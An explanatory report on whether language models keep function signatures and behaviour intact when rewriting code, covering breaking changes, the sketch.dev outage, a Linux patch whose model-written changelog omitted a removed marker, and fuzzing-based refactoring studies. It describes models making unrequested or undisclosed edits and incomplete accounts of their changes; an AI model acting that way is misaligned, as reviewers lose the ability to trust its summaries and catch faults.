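# Do Language Models Preserve Function Signatures and Behaviour When They Rewrite Existing Code?

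## What it means for a rewrite to preserve an interface and its behaviour

Much of the programming that large language models do is changing existing code. A programmer asks for a bug fix, a new option or a tidier layout, and the model returns a changed version of one or more files. Coding agents also let a model open files, edit them and run commands without a person approving each step. In both cases, the request usually covers only a small part of the program. The code the model must change to carry out the request is the target region, and the rest of the program should keep working as before.

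A model can make the requested change and still damage the rest of the code, for example by renaming something that another file refers to or altering a result it wasn't asked to alter. Programmers have long broken each other's code in these ways, so software engineering already has terms for these problems and tools for finding them.

### One function and its callers

A short Python function can introduce most of the terms. It calculates payment due dates as day numbers, counted from the start of the year.

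```python
# schedule.py
def due_dates(start: int, count: int, gap: int = 7, *, skip=()) -> list[int]:
    """Days on which payments fall due, leaving out any day in skip."""
    days = [start + gap * i for i in range(count)]
    return [d for d in days if d not in skip]
```

Two other files use it (without their import lines here):

```python
# billing.py
dates = due_dates(10, 4)
print(len(dates), "payments, the last on day", dates[-1])

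# reminders.py
for day in due_dates(10, 4, gap=14, skip={24}):
    print("Send a reminder on day", day)
```

Code that calls a function is its caller, and callers are often in another file or project. Here `billing.py` prints that there are 4 payments, the last on day 31, and `reminders.py` prints days 10, 38 and 52.

Python matches the values in a call to the function's parameters by position or by name. In `due_dates(10, 4)`, the 10 goes to `start` and the 4 to `count` because of their order. `gap` defaults to 7, so a caller may leave it out, as `billing.py` does. The asterisk makes `skip` keyword-only, which means callers can pass it only by name. Talin (2006) proposed such parameters in *PEP 3102*, one of the Python Enhancement Proposals in which Python's developers argue for changes to the language. Hastings, Galindo Salgado and colleagues (2018) point out in *PEP 570* that once a caller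 passes an argument by name, the library's author cannot rename that parameter without breaking the call. They proposed a marker for positional-only parameters, which callers cannot pass by name, partly so that authors could rename them freely.

A function's signature consists of its name, its parameters (with their order, names, defaults and types) and its return type. *Callables*, the chapter on functions in Python's typing specification, defines it slightly more narrowly, including whether a parameter has a default but not the default's value. Under that definition, changing `gap=7` to `gap=30` leaves the signature the same, although `billing.py` would print a different date.

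The interface of a file or library is everything in it that other code can use: public functions, classes, constructors and constants, with their signatures. Python programmers mark private names with a leading underscore, but that is only a convention. Griffe's *Checking APIs*, the manual page of a tool that compares versions of Python packages, concedes that no generally agreed definition of a public interface exists and settles for "your public API is what you say it is". (API, for application programming interface, is the common abbreviation.)

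Callers also rely on a function's contract, which its signature doesn't record: the values it returns, the errors it raises, its side effects (such as writing a file) and whether it modifies its inputs. The contract of `due_dates` includes returning an empty list when `count` is 0 and leaving `skip` unchanged. *PEP 387*, Python's compatibility policy (Peterson, 2009), protects return values, side effects and exceptions for any given set of arguments, but allows reasonable bug fixes. This allowance makes a rewrite harder to judge, because a bug fix is a change of behaviour that somebody wanted. When Python's developers discussed Python-Dev's *draft pep* on compatibility, one of them suggested that the same arguments should give the same result in the next release, even if the function has gained a new parameter. Another replied that this criterion works only if return values are all that matters,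 and asked about side effects and exceptions.

A breaking change alters the interface or the contract in a way that can make existing callers fail or misbehave. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 97 studies of these changes and divides them into syntactic ones, which alter the interface, and behavioural ones, which leave it intact but alter what happens at run time. In one set of 296 behavioural incompatibilities in Java libraries, 55% concerned return values, 35% exceptions and 10% internal state or side effects. Programmers also come to depend on behaviour that a library's author never intended to promise, which makes the limits of any contract unclear.

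### Ways to check a rewrite

Compilers for languages such as Java reject a call that does not match the function's signature. Python does not check this before a program starts, so many Python programmers run a separate type checker, such as mypy, which compares calls with the type annotations in the code (the `: int` and `-> list[int]` above). The *Typing Specification* allows a checker to ignore any function that has no annotations.

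Existing tests run the code on inputs that someone chose earlier and compare the results with what that person expected. API comparison tools compare the signatures of two versions without running either. Many of these tools parse each version into a syntax tree, a structured form of the program, which lets them ignore spacing and comments. Researchers have used this method to count breaking changes in coding agents' work. Differential testing runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and compares the results. Differential fuzzing does the same with large numbers of software-generated inputs, and researchers have used it on Python functions that models restructured.

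Finally, a person can read the diff, which lists the lines removed and added between two versions. In many projects, reviewers do this for each pull request, a proposed set of changes, before adding it to the project.

### Five rewrites of the same function

Suppose a model makes one of the following changes to `schedule.py` and touches neither of the other files.

| Rewrite | `billing.py` | `reminders.py` |
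|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 payments, the last on day 31 | days 10, 38, 52 |
| Add `last=None` after `skip` | as before | as before |
| Rename `gap` to `interval` | as before | error at the call |
| Swap `start` and `count` | 10 payments, the last on day 67 | ten reminders, days 4 to 130 |
| Change the default of `gap` to 30 | 4 payments, the last on day 100 | as before |
| Return a generator instead of a list | error at `len(dates)` | as before |

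**Adding an optional parameter.** The new `last` parameter drops any date after a given day and has no effect at its default of `None`. The change is compatible because every call that worked before still works. Under Python's typing rules, one function can stand in for another if it accepts every combination of arguments that the other accepts and returns a suitable type. The change should pass a type checker, the old tests and an API comparison, and a reader of the diff sees an addition with a harmless default. The parameter's position still matters, because if the model had put `last=None` between `count` and `gap`, a call such as `due_dates(10, 4, 14)` would have passed the 14 to `last` instead of `gap`.

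If a rewrite renames the parameter `gap`, `reminders.py` fails with an error about an unexpected keyword argument, while `billing.py`, which never uses the name, runs as before. A type checker reports the bad call before the program runs, if it checks `reminders.py`. An API comparison lists `gap` as a removed parameter. A test finds the fault only if it passes `gap` by name or runs `reminders.py`. Someone reading the diff can easily see the rename but has to search for the broken call, because it is in a file that the diff does not include.

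**Reordering parameters.** This change is worse because both parameters are integers, so `due_dates(10, 4)` is still valid but now produces ten dates from day 4 instead of four dates from day 10. The diff shows only two swapped names on one line. A type checker would catch the swap only if the parameters had different types. A test that compares the actual dates fails unless it uses equal numbers, as in `due_dates(4, 4)`. Griffe reports moved positional parameters, and its documentation recommends keyword-only parameters as a precaution because their order doesn't matter.

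If a rewrite changes the default value of `gap` from 7 to 30, every call still runs, and only callers that omit `gap` get different dates. The change passes type checking and any test that supplies `gap` or checks only the number of payments. An API comparison can catch it, because the new default appears in the source. A reader will see the change too, but may not know which callers depended on the 7. Chen and colleagues recount a real case from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. Its developers changed the default of one classifier setting from "auto" to "scale", and the accuracy of an unchanged client program rose from 0.05 to 0.82 with no error raised. A different change of default could as easily have lowered accuracy. A study in the same review counted 93 changed defaults across scikit-learn, NumPy and pandas, and found that 35% of the scikit-learn client programs it examined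 were vulnerable to them.

A model can make a function return a generator instead of a list by changing the square brackets on its last line to round ones. A generator produces items one at a time as a loop needs them, which saves memory on long sequences. The parameters stay the same and the call succeeds, but `billing.py` fails on the next line because a generator has no length. The failure would be worse in a caller that looped over the dates twice, because the second loop would do nothing and raise no error.

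Type checkers and tests catch the generator only in some cases. If the annotation `-> list[int]` is still in place, a type checker reports an error on the `return` line. If the model changed the annotation to match, the checker reports an error in `billing.py` instead, and without annotations it may report nothing. A test that compares the result with a list fails, but one that loops over the result or first converts it to a list passes. Griffe's documentation marks changed return types as "not yet supported", and a person reviewing the `return` line would see only two changed characters.

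Breaking changes in published libraries are more often changes of behaviour than of signature. Among 1,519 breaking changes in packages from npm, the main JavaScript registry, 68% were behavioural and under 9% were changes of signature, according to a study summarised in a review by Chen and colleagues. Researchers have nevertheless paid more attention to syntactic changes. The review attributes this to ease of measurement, since a program can list changed signatures, but someone has to write a test or read the code to find changed behaviour. The npm figures cover library releases, so they don't measure how often a language model makes either kind of change.

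### Three failures that can occur separately

A rewrite can do damage by breaking a signature, changing behaviour outside the target region, or making an undeclared change, which is an edit that the model's summary, commit message or pull-request description does not mention. These problems often occur together, but none of them implies another.

A model might add the option, rename `gap` to `interval`, and list the rename in its summary. The function still returns the same dates for the same values, and the programmer knows about every change. But `reminders.py` crashes because it passes `gap` by name, and the new signature no longer accepts that name.

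Or the model might add the option and, without being asked, also make the function raise an error when `count` is 0, explaining in the pull request that a schedule with no payments looked like a mistake. Every existing call still fits the signature, but a caller that used to get an empty list for a settled account now gets an exception.

An undeclared change can be harmless to every caller. Suppose the model adds the option but also renames the local variable `days` to `schedule` without mentioning the rename in its summary. Results stay the same, and no test could fail. This is still over-editing, which means changing more code than the request requires, even if the code works. The reviewer has extra lines to read, and one who relies on the summary would also miss an unreported change from `gap=7` to `gap=30`.

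These failures can occur independently, so passing a check for one is little evidence that the others are absent. A type checker or an API comparison can find the renamed parameter, but finding the new exception requires a test or a differential run with `count` at 0. Someone has to compare the diff with the description to establish whether the model disclosed an edit, because running the program can't show this.

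### Refactoring and functional equivalence

Some requests ask for no change of behaviour. Fowler (2004), in *Definition Of Refactoring*, describes refactoring as changing a program's internal structure to make it easier to understand and modify "without changing its observable behavior". The target region may then be an entire file, but every result should stay the same. The Code Whisperer's *what is refactoring* notes that, under a strict reading of this definition, almost any non-trivial change risks altering something observable, if only the running time. Anyone who applies the definition therefore has to decide which observations count. With the generator above, callers that loop over the dates once see no difference, so whether the change was a refactoring depends on whether the contract required a list.

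Studies of language models have not settled this either. In *Software Refactoring Research with Large Language Models*, Martinez, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies from a search that ended in September 2025. The meaning of "accuracy" varied so much between studies that the reviewers call for a standard measure. They also report that the models often produced erroneous code and struggled with more complex refactorings. Most of those models are well behind the ones programmers use now.

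A stricter notion is functional equivalence: two versions of a program give the same results on every permitted input. *EquiBench* (2025), a benchmark of 2,400 pairs of programs, uses nearly the same definition (identical outputs for all possible inputs) to test how well language models reason about code. It would be the ideal acceptance check, the automatic test that decides whether to let an edit through. Unfortunately no program can perform it for every pair of programs, and the reason fits in a few lines. Let `P` be any program that takes no input and prints nothing, and consider two functions:

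```python
def f(x):
    return x

def g(x):
    P()
    return x
```

If `P` finishes, `g` returns whatever `f` returns, so the two are equivalent. If `P` runs for ever, `g` never returns, so they are not. A tool that could always decide equivalence could therefore also decide whether any given `P` finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that, so the equivalence tool cannot exist either. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable.

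The result rules out a method that works on all pairs of programs, but many individual pairs can still be proved equivalent. Rewrites are good candidates because the old and new versions usually share most of their code. *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* (2022) describes tools that prove closely related versions equivalent. Researchers believe this is easier in practice than proving a program correct from scratch, and the programmer doesn't have to write a specification. Because the general problem is undecidable, any such tool will fail to reach an answer on some pairs.

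The usual fallback is to run both versions on many inputs, often random ones. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (2025) traces this practice to work on compilers and refactoring software from before language models. A single input on which the versions behave differently proves they are not equivalent, but matching results only show that they agree on the inputs tested. For `due_dates`, three whole numbers between 0 and 999 allow a billion combinations, even before varying `skip`.

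The way a test calls the function matters as much as the number of calls. If the test always supplies `gap`, it never uses the default and cannot detect that it changed from 7 to 30. If it passes every argument by name, it will miss the swap of `start` and `count`. If it converts both results to lists before comparing them, it cannot distinguish the generator from the original's return value.

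## Code altered while being moved: the sketch.dev outage and a Linux kernel patch

Programmers often move code without meaning to change it, for example when a file has grown too long. A reviewer who recognises a move expects the code to stay the same. At sketch.dev in July 2025, a model changed one word in a block it was moving, and the site went down. A few months earlier, a model converting Linux code to a newer style had left out a marker, probably without doing any harm. Human reviewers missed both changes.

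### The sketch.dev outages

Sketch.dev, the website of the coding agent Sketch, had more than one outage on 15 July 2025. Its engineers' blog post, *Our first outage from LLM-written code* (2025), traces them to a change a model made while moving a block of the site's Go code from one file to another. In an error branch, the model replaced `break` with `continue`.

The loop below has the same fault. It is a made-up example, including the comment.

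```go
for {
    items, err := fetch(page)
    if err != nil {
        // note the problem and continue
        log.Print(err)
        break // in the new file: continue
    }
    if len(items) == 0 {
        break
    }
    show(items)
    page++
}
```

A Go `for` loop with no condition repeats until something inside it stops it. With `break`, the program logs the error when a fetch fails and leaves the loop. With `continue`, it requests the same page again because `page` hasn't changed, and it keeps doing so without a pause for as long as the error persists. The two versions behave the same if every fetch succeeds.

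The engineers first blamed slow database queries, which was reasonable because a loop that never pauses can occupy a whole processor core and slow down other work on the same machine. Code that had supposedly only been moved to another file was a less obvious cause.

A person had reviewed the change before it went live. In an ordinary diff, a moved block appears twice, as removed lines in one file and added lines in another. Someone who sees that the code has moved has little reason to compare the two copies word by word, and with two long blocks in different files it is hard to do by eye. Comparing the removed block directly with the added one would have reduced the whole edit to this:

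```diff
-        break
+        continue
```

Most automatic checks would have missed it too. The compiler accepts either word at that point, and no signature changed. A test could have found the fault only by making the fetch fail, and the test would then have hung instead of reporting a wrong value. Differential testing would also have needed a run with an error, because the old and new versions behave the same otherwise.

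### Why retyping can change code

According to the engineers, their agent could not move a block of code directly, so it deleted the text from one file and retyped it in the other. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to how probable it is given everything before it. When the model retypes a block, the original is usually still in its context and makes the original word very probable, but the surrounding text also influences the choice. A comment near the `break` contained the word "continue", and the engineers think this word influenced the model more than the original code did.

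Even a very low error rate matters if a model retypes a lot of code. Suppose a model gets 99,999 of every 100,000 tokens right. Each time it moves a block of 1,000 tokens, it has about a 1% chance of introducing an error, and over 300 such moves the chance of at least one error is about 95%. This rate is hypothetical, and real errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. If the engineers are right, errors cluster where the surrounding code suggests a plausible alternative, and those are also the errors that a compiler and a tired reviewer are most likely to accept.

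The engineers' explanation fits what happened, but a single incident can't confirm it. The model may instead have treated the comment as a statement of what the code should do and changed the keyword to match. This would be an unrequested edit rather than a copying error, but the diff would look the same. To test the explanation, researchers could have a model move the same block many times, with and without the word "continue" in the comment, and count how often the keyword changes. A difference would show that the comment matters, but not whether the change was a copying error or an edit. A second run with a misleading word in an unrelated comment might distinguish the two.

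The engineers' remedy works under either explanation. They gave the agent a clipboard tool. The model specifies which lines to move, and ordinary software copies them exactly to the new place, so the model never has to reproduce them. Any change to the block requires a separate edit. Edit formats raise the same problem more generally, because they determine how much text a model must reproduce for any change. However, a clipboard helps only when the model uses it, and a moved block often needs small adjustments to fit its new file.

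They also asked for diffs that detect changes inside moved blocks. Git already does part of this. Its `--color-moved` option shows moved lines in a separate colour and leaves altered lines in the usual colours for additions and removals. The reviewer still has to turn the option on and notice a single altered line in a long block.

### A marker missing from a Linux patch

Developers submit changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, as patches. Each patch has a changelog that describes what it does and why, and a maintainer of that part of the kernel decides whether to accept it. In June 2025 the kernel developer Sasha Levin told a conference that a model had written all of one patch submitted in his name, including the changelog. He had reviewed and tested the patch, and it had gone into Linux 6.15. *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025)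 covered the talk for LWN, a news site that reports on kernel development.

The patch concerned a hash table, a structure for finding stored items quickly, in the code that traces what the kernel is doing. It replaced hand-written code with the kernel's standard hash-table macros. Levin presented it as a good example of the small, well-defined tasks that models do well. The old code gave the table's size as 128 and the new macro needed a power of two, so the model wrote 7, because 2⁷ is 128. It also removed an operation that the new code no longer needed. But one line lost something else. The old declaration of the table ended with a marker:

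```c
static struct hlist_head event_hash[EVENT_HASHSIZE] __read_mostly;
```

The line that the model wrote in its place has no marker:

```c
static DEFINE_HASHTABLE(event_hash, EVENT_HASH_BITS);
```

The marker `__read_mostly` affects speed, not results. A processor core keeps copies of recently used memory in its cache, in blocks called cache lines, commonly 64 bytes long. When one core writes to a line, the other cores must discard their copies and fetch the line again. A variable that hardly ever changes can therefore be slow to read if it shares a line with one that changes constantly. The build tools store variables marked `__read_mostly` in a separate area with others that rarely change.

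A reader of LWN spotted the omission on the day Corbet's article appeared, and pointed out that the kernel has a second macro, `DEFINE_READ_MOSTLY_HASHTABLE`, which would have kept the marker. Another commenter doubted that the loss mattered, because only the two ends of so large a table can share a cache line with other variables. The table's size supports this, since its 128 entries take up 1,024 bytes on a 64-bit machine, enough to fill sixteen lines. The commenter added that newer kernel guidance is to use the marker sparingly, so removing it might be an improvement. But the removal isn't in the changelog, as it would have been if it were deliberate.

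The maintainer who had accepted the patch joined the discussion as nevets. In *ReviewGPT*, nevets (2025) explained that he had missed the removal because he thought Levin had written the patch, and Levin would not have "lightly removed" the marker without mentioning it. He first thought the omission was a bug, since the table hardly changes after the kernel starts. He then decided that the marker could probably go, because the table serves only trace output, where speed isn't critical. "But it should have been a separate patch," he wrote. A separate patch would have had its own changelog, and somebody would have had to explain the removal.

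The model wrote both the code and the changelog, and the changelog didn't mention that the marker had been removed. No test of the kernel's results could have caught the removal, because the results were the same. The maintainer relied on the rule of thumb that if the changelog doesn't mention something, the author didn't mean to change it. That works well with an experienced colleague, because a person who deletes a marker usually knows they have done so.

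The patch is weaker evidence than the sketch.dev outage for the idea that retyping causes errors. The model was converting the line to a different macro, so a copy-and-paste tool would not have helped. People make the same mistake when they switch to a new interface and overlook an option that the old code used.

### Would disclosure have helped?

In another comment on Corbet's article, the maintainer called the missing marker a "red herring" and said the real issue was transparency. He had suspected that a script produced the patch, and regretted not asking. He said he would have looked more closely if he had known that a model wrote all of it, and he believed he would then have caught the omission. Levin replied that for over a decade kernel developers had been sending patches made with tools such as Coccinelle, which rewrites C code according to a script, without a special tag. The maintainer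 answered that those patches normally name the tool in the changelog. When he submitted such patches, he also included the script so that others could check it.

Knowing that a model wrote a patch may make a reviewer more careful, but the reviewer still has to find the line that needs attention. The reader who found the omission knew that a model had written the patch and was looking for faults. Levin also knew, and he had written the header file that contains the new macros, but he admitted, "I missed it too."

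Some commenters thought the tool was irrelevant because reviewers should judge whether a patch is correct, however it was made. One reply was that reviewers learn from experience which mistakes people tend to make, and that models make different ones. If so, a reviewer who doesn't know a model was involved will look for the wrong mistakes. The missing marker only partly fits this argument, because a person could easily have dropped it, and the maintainer was misled by his trust in a particular person.

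### The kernel's disclosure rules

Corbet (2025) writes in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* that the patch arguably set off the kernel community's wider debate on AI assistance. By August 2025, developers had proposed several tags for marking a model's contribution, including `Generated-by`, `Co-developed-by` and `Assisted-by`. Supporters wanted to be able to find every patch a given tool had produced, in case the tool turned out to cause bugs or copyright problems. Others thought the information mattered only during review and belonged in the cover letter, a message that introduces a series of patches and isn't part of the code's permanent history. Most participants favoured a tag.

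In January 2026 the Linux kernel project added *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* to its documentation. The guidelines apply when a tool has created a meaningful part of a contribution. Contributors should name the tools they used, identify the parts affected, describe their testing and include the prompts or a summary of them. Spelling fixes and mechanical renaming are exempt. Levin's patch would have fallen under the guidelines for two reasons, because they cover both generated code and changelogs written by a model. Maintainers may examine such work more strictly or reject it. Dave Hansen, who submitted the text, described it in Linux kernel documentation (2026) as a restatement of existing practice with "no new or unique rules", much as the maintainer had argued about Coccinelle.

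The second document, *AI Coding Assistants* in the Linux kernel documentation, came out with Linux 7.0 and introduced the `Assisted-by` tag. It also forbids AI agents to add a `Signed-off-by` line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. A person must add that line, review all the generated code and take full responsibility for it. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), Levin had promised to put the rules in writing but had not committed to enforcing them.

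The tag at first named the model and its version. In July 2026 Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, cut it to `Assisted-by: LLM`, arguing that the names gave software companies free advertising and were of little use to maintainers. In October Levin himself proposed dropping the requirement. Only about 10% of the 18,533 commits (recorded changes) he counted in the forthcoming Linux 7.3 had the tag, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), although developers believe AI use is much more common. Many contributors didn't know about the rule, and others left the tag out on purpose. A maintainer could therefore infer almost nothing from a missing tag, and its absence might even have encouraged the assumption that had let the `__read_mostly` change through.

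Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, objected that the project should state its expectations even if some people ignore them. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, rejected restrictions on particular tools and said developers should understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use. Several prominent maintainers supported Levin's proposal, but as of 16 October 2026 it was not yet part of the kernel.

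Dropping the tag would leave the January guidelines in place, so contributors would still have to disclose generated content. According to an LWN report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers still want to know how a patch was made but now prefer to read it in the cover letter. Disclosure there would have met the complaint about Levin's patch, since the maintainer wanted to know before he accepted it. It would be less help to anyone investigating a fault years later, and LPAR objects that nobody will then be able to tell easily whether a model wrote the defective code.

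The project has also begun to use models as reviewers. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) describes a system that runs several models on each patch, partly so that one model's invented findings can be checked against the others. This kind of review doesn't depend on authors honestly disclosing the tools they used, but the models would still have to detect that a marker had disappeared from the end of a line.

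## Refactored Python functions compared with their originals on random inputs

The sketch.dev outage and the kernel patch were single incidents, so they don't show how often models change behaviour they should have kept. To measure that, researchers need many rewrites and a way to check each one without reading it. Refactoring suits this kind of experiment because the refactored code should give the same output as the original on every input.

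In February 2026, Dristi and Dwyer asked six models to refactor 364 short Python programs and compared each result with the original on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs (*A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*). Depending on the model, 19% to 35% of the refactorings they analysed behaved differently from the original.

### The experiment

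The programs came from three collections that researchers normally use to test code generation. HumanEval and MBPP contain single functions, and APPS contains complete small programs. Dristi and Dwyer took all 164 problems from HumanEval and 100 from each of the others.

Each model received two prompts for every program. One asked for a faster version, and the other asked the model to remove redundancy and make the code more concise. Both allowed the model to return the original unchanged if it couldn't make the change safely. An unchanged program counts as equivalent, so a model could easily avoid errors by returning the original.

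Six models, two prompts and 364 programs made 4,368 refactorings. Dristi and Dwyer discarded those that timed out or didn't compile, which left 3,538.

The first step is to work out which inputs are permitted. A function that searches a sorted list doesn't have to work on an unsorted one, so a difference in output there wouldn't be a fault. Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, had already done this for the same collections. They gave GPT-4 each problem's description and an example input, had it write rules for producing valid inputs, and checked the rules by hand. For instance, one MBPP problem takes a sorted list and its length, so the second input must equal the number of items in the list.

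Atheris, a fuzzer for Python, then generates 2,000 inputs for a function or 1,000 for a complete program, which takes longer to run. A fuzzer makes new inputs by altering earlier ones and keeps the useful ones, such as those that reach code no earlier input reached. The checker runs both versions on every input and classifies the refactoring as non-equivalent if their outputs differ on any of them.

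Text similarity can be a very poor guide to whether two versions of a function behave the same, although measuring it would take much less work than running them. In an example from the 2025 paper, replacing `!=` with `==` in a function that recognises palindromes left the text 99% similar but made every result wrong. A one-line rewrite of the same function was only 48% similar but always gave the right result.

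### Results by model and task

The table shows the percentage of refactorings that changed behaviour. In the middle columns, the first number is for simplifying the code and the second is for speeding it up.

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | APPS | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 / 20 | 16 / 27 | 20 / 29 | 18.6 |
| Olmo-3 | 19 / 14 | 13 / 9 | 44 / 28 | 21.7 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 13 / 18 | 27 / 18 | 30 / 28 | 22.0 |
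| CodeLlama | 33 / 31 | 24 / 23 | 27 / 16 | 26.2 |
| StarChat2 | 26 / 32 | 33 / 32 | 46 / 35 | 34.2 |
| Codestral | 24 / 27 | 36 / 51 | 40 / 42 | 35.1 |

The rate was highest on APPS, at 32%, compared with 25% on MBPP and 22% on HumanEval. Dristi and Dwyer attribute this to the greater complexity of complete programs. (One count is puzzling, though. A hundred APPS programs refactored twelve times make 1,200 refactorings, but the paper reports analysing 1,265, so the rates by collection may be slightly off.)

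About 26% of the refactored functions were not equivalent to their originals, whether the models were asked to simplify the code or speed it up. Dristi and Dwyer had expected simplifying to be safer, since it usually needs only small edits, while faster code often needs a different algorithm. GPT-4o and Codestral did change behaviour less often when simplifying, on all three collections, but Olmo-3 and CodeLlama did so less often when speeding code up. Some models may have returned the original more often when asked for speed, but the paper doesn't report how often that happened.

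Of the 933 non-equivalent refactorings, 202 (21.65%) passed all the tests supplied with the collections, so anyone relying on those tests alone would have accepted them as correct.

### Why a few tests miss rare differences

Suppose a function decides which of two bidders wins, and a tie goes to the first:

```python
def winner(first, second):
    if second > first:
        return "second"
    return "first"
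```

A model asked to simplify it might return this:

```python
def winner(first, second):
    return "first" if first > second else "second"
```

The two versions disagree only on ties, which the new one gives to the second bidder. If each bid is a random whole number from 0 to 999, the probability *p* that an input is a tie is 0.001. The probability that *n* independent inputs include no tie, and so don't reveal the difference, is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is about 99% for eight inputs and 14% for 2,000.

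The next table gives the chance of a miss for other values. MBPP has about 3 tests per problem, HumanEval 8 and APPS 21.

| Share of inputs that differ | 3 inputs | 8 inputs | 21 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 2,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 73% | 43% | 11% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 97% | 92% | 81% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.7% | 99% | 98% | 37% | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.97% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 90% | 82% |

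It takes about 3,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of finding a difference that affects one input in 1,000. The 2025 version of the check repeated each comparison five times. If the 2026 study did the same, it tested each function on up to 10,000 inputs, which would almost always be enough to find a difference that rare.

The formula is only a guide, because a fuzzer's inputs aren't independent and *p* depends on how the fuzzer generates them. If the bids ranged up to four billion, 2,000 random pairs would almost certainly not include a tie, though a programmer writing tests by hand might well think of trying one.

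The collections' tests caught 731 of the 933 faulty refactorings, more than the lower rows of the table would suggest. Either most of the faults affected a large share of inputs, or the tests happened to include the inputs that exposed them. The 2025 paper makes the first explanation plausible. It includes 2,652 program versions with one small automatic change each, and on average these matched the original's output on only 9% of inputs.

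More tests per problem didn't help as much as the formula predicts. The APPS tests missed 22% of the faulty refactorings, about the same as the MBPP tests, although APPS has seven times as many tests per problem. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many APPS tests exercise the same paths through the code. The faults in longer programs might also be subtler.

### What the check leaves out

The 830 discarded refactorings are 19% of the total. A programmer notices at once when code doesn't compile, but a timeout can be more serious. A rewrite with an endless loop, like the one at sketch.dev, could have been discarded as a timeout. If all 830 counted as failures, the overall failure rate would rise from 26% to 40%. That is an upper limit, since some of the discarded programs may only have been slow.

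The check also compares only what a program returns or prints, so a rewrite that creates an extra file or modifies a list its caller still needs would pass. If a rewrite renames a function, a test program that calls it by its old name can't run the new version. *SemaDiff* (2026) reports that fuzzing works poorly for refactorings that rename things.

Fuzzing sometimes misses even output differences that ordinary tests find. In October, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) automated their method in *DIFUZZI* and tried it on 500 pairs of Python and Java programs. A model now writes the code that generates valid inputs, and the tool checks that code before using it. The researchers used the benchmarks' tests, often hundreds per problem, to establish which pairs differed. The tool detected every difference caused by a single small edit, but only 92% of those between independently written programs, although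 its inputs covered nearly every branch of the original programs (96% in Python and 99% in Java). Even inputs that cover every branch can miss a difference. For example, (5, 3) and (3, 5) cover every branch of both versions of `winner` but don't test a tie.

Language models were less reliable at comparing the independently written programs by reading them. Kimi K2.5 detected 82% of the differences, Gemini 2.5 Flash 75% and Qwen 2.5 Coder 51%. Only 11% of the inputs that Qwen gave as proof of a difference produced one, whereas DIFUZZI runs each input before reporting it.

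GPT-5.2 Thinking made the opposite error in *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (2026). It judged that 197 of 217 Python refactorings changed behaviour, but an expert had labelled 133 of those 197 as safe. Some of its warnings were conditional, for example that a change "could raise an exception". The expert judged only the code in the diff, so part of the disagreement may be about which effects should count. The model did find real faults, including a function defined too late in the file for the class that needed it.

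### Results for 2026 models

The models in the February study are well behind current ones, and they worked from a single prompt. Coding agents can run the program and correct their mistakes before they finish. *FrontierRefactor* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents in October on 60 tasks that asked for faster code with the same behaviour. The tasks covered seven languages and ranged from 18 to 48,000 lines, and each agent tried every task three times. An attempt passed only if it matched the original on every hidden check of return values, errors, printed output and exit codes.

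DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash preserved behaviour in 80% of its attempts, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 in 79% each, GPT-5.6 Sol in 70%, Claude Fable 5 in 64% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 57%. These averages include many rewrites into another language, which failed far more often. When the agents edited the code in place, as in Dristi and Dwyer's experiment, 86.5% of attempts passed.

Roughly one in seven in-place edits still changed behaviour. This isn't directly comparable with the 26% from February, because many of the programs were much larger and there were fewer checks (typically 57 per task). The remaining faults could be very small. In one Python task, an agent replaced network-address calculations with faster bit operations and passed 1,564 of 1,567 assertions. The three it failed concerned obscure rules for subnet masks, which mark off part of an address. A random sample of eight assertions from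 that set would have missed the fault about 98% of the time.

Of the 774 attempts that passed the behaviour checks, only 42.5% were measurably faster. One rewritten C++ image parser gave the same results as before but took about thirty times as long.

A newer model can break working code more often than the one it replaces. *TensorBench* (2026) reports how often agents' patches to a numerical computing framework broke tests that had passed before. The rate fell from 27.1% with Claude 4.6 to 16.1% with Claude 4.7. With Codex, it rose from 28.1% in version 5.3 to 36.7% in version 5.4, then fell to 23.6% in version 5.5, although each Codex version completed more tasks than the one before.

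*REFINE* (2026) compares refactorings without running them, so its results cover only the form of the code. Opus 4.8 preserved public method signatures in 94% of 450 cases, GPT-5.5 in 93% and Gemini 3.1 in 86%.

### Proving that two versions agree

A proof of equivalence covers every permitted input, however rare. One approach, bounded model checking, treats the inputs as unknowns and searches for values that make the outputs differ. For `winner`, it would quickly find that the outputs differ when there is a tie.

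Loops are harder to check because the checker follows them only for a fixed number of repetitions and misses any difference that appears later. *VERT* (2024), which used models to translate programs into Rust, applied three checks of increasing strength: generated tests, a bounded check and a full proof. Few programs reached the full proof because the proof tool was too slow.

Models can now write such proofs. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 189 functions in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. For each function *f*, the model had to write a faster function *f′* and prove that *f*(*x*) = *f′*(*x*) for every valid *x*. Lean checked the proof against an untouched copy of *f*, so the model couldn't succeed by altering the original.

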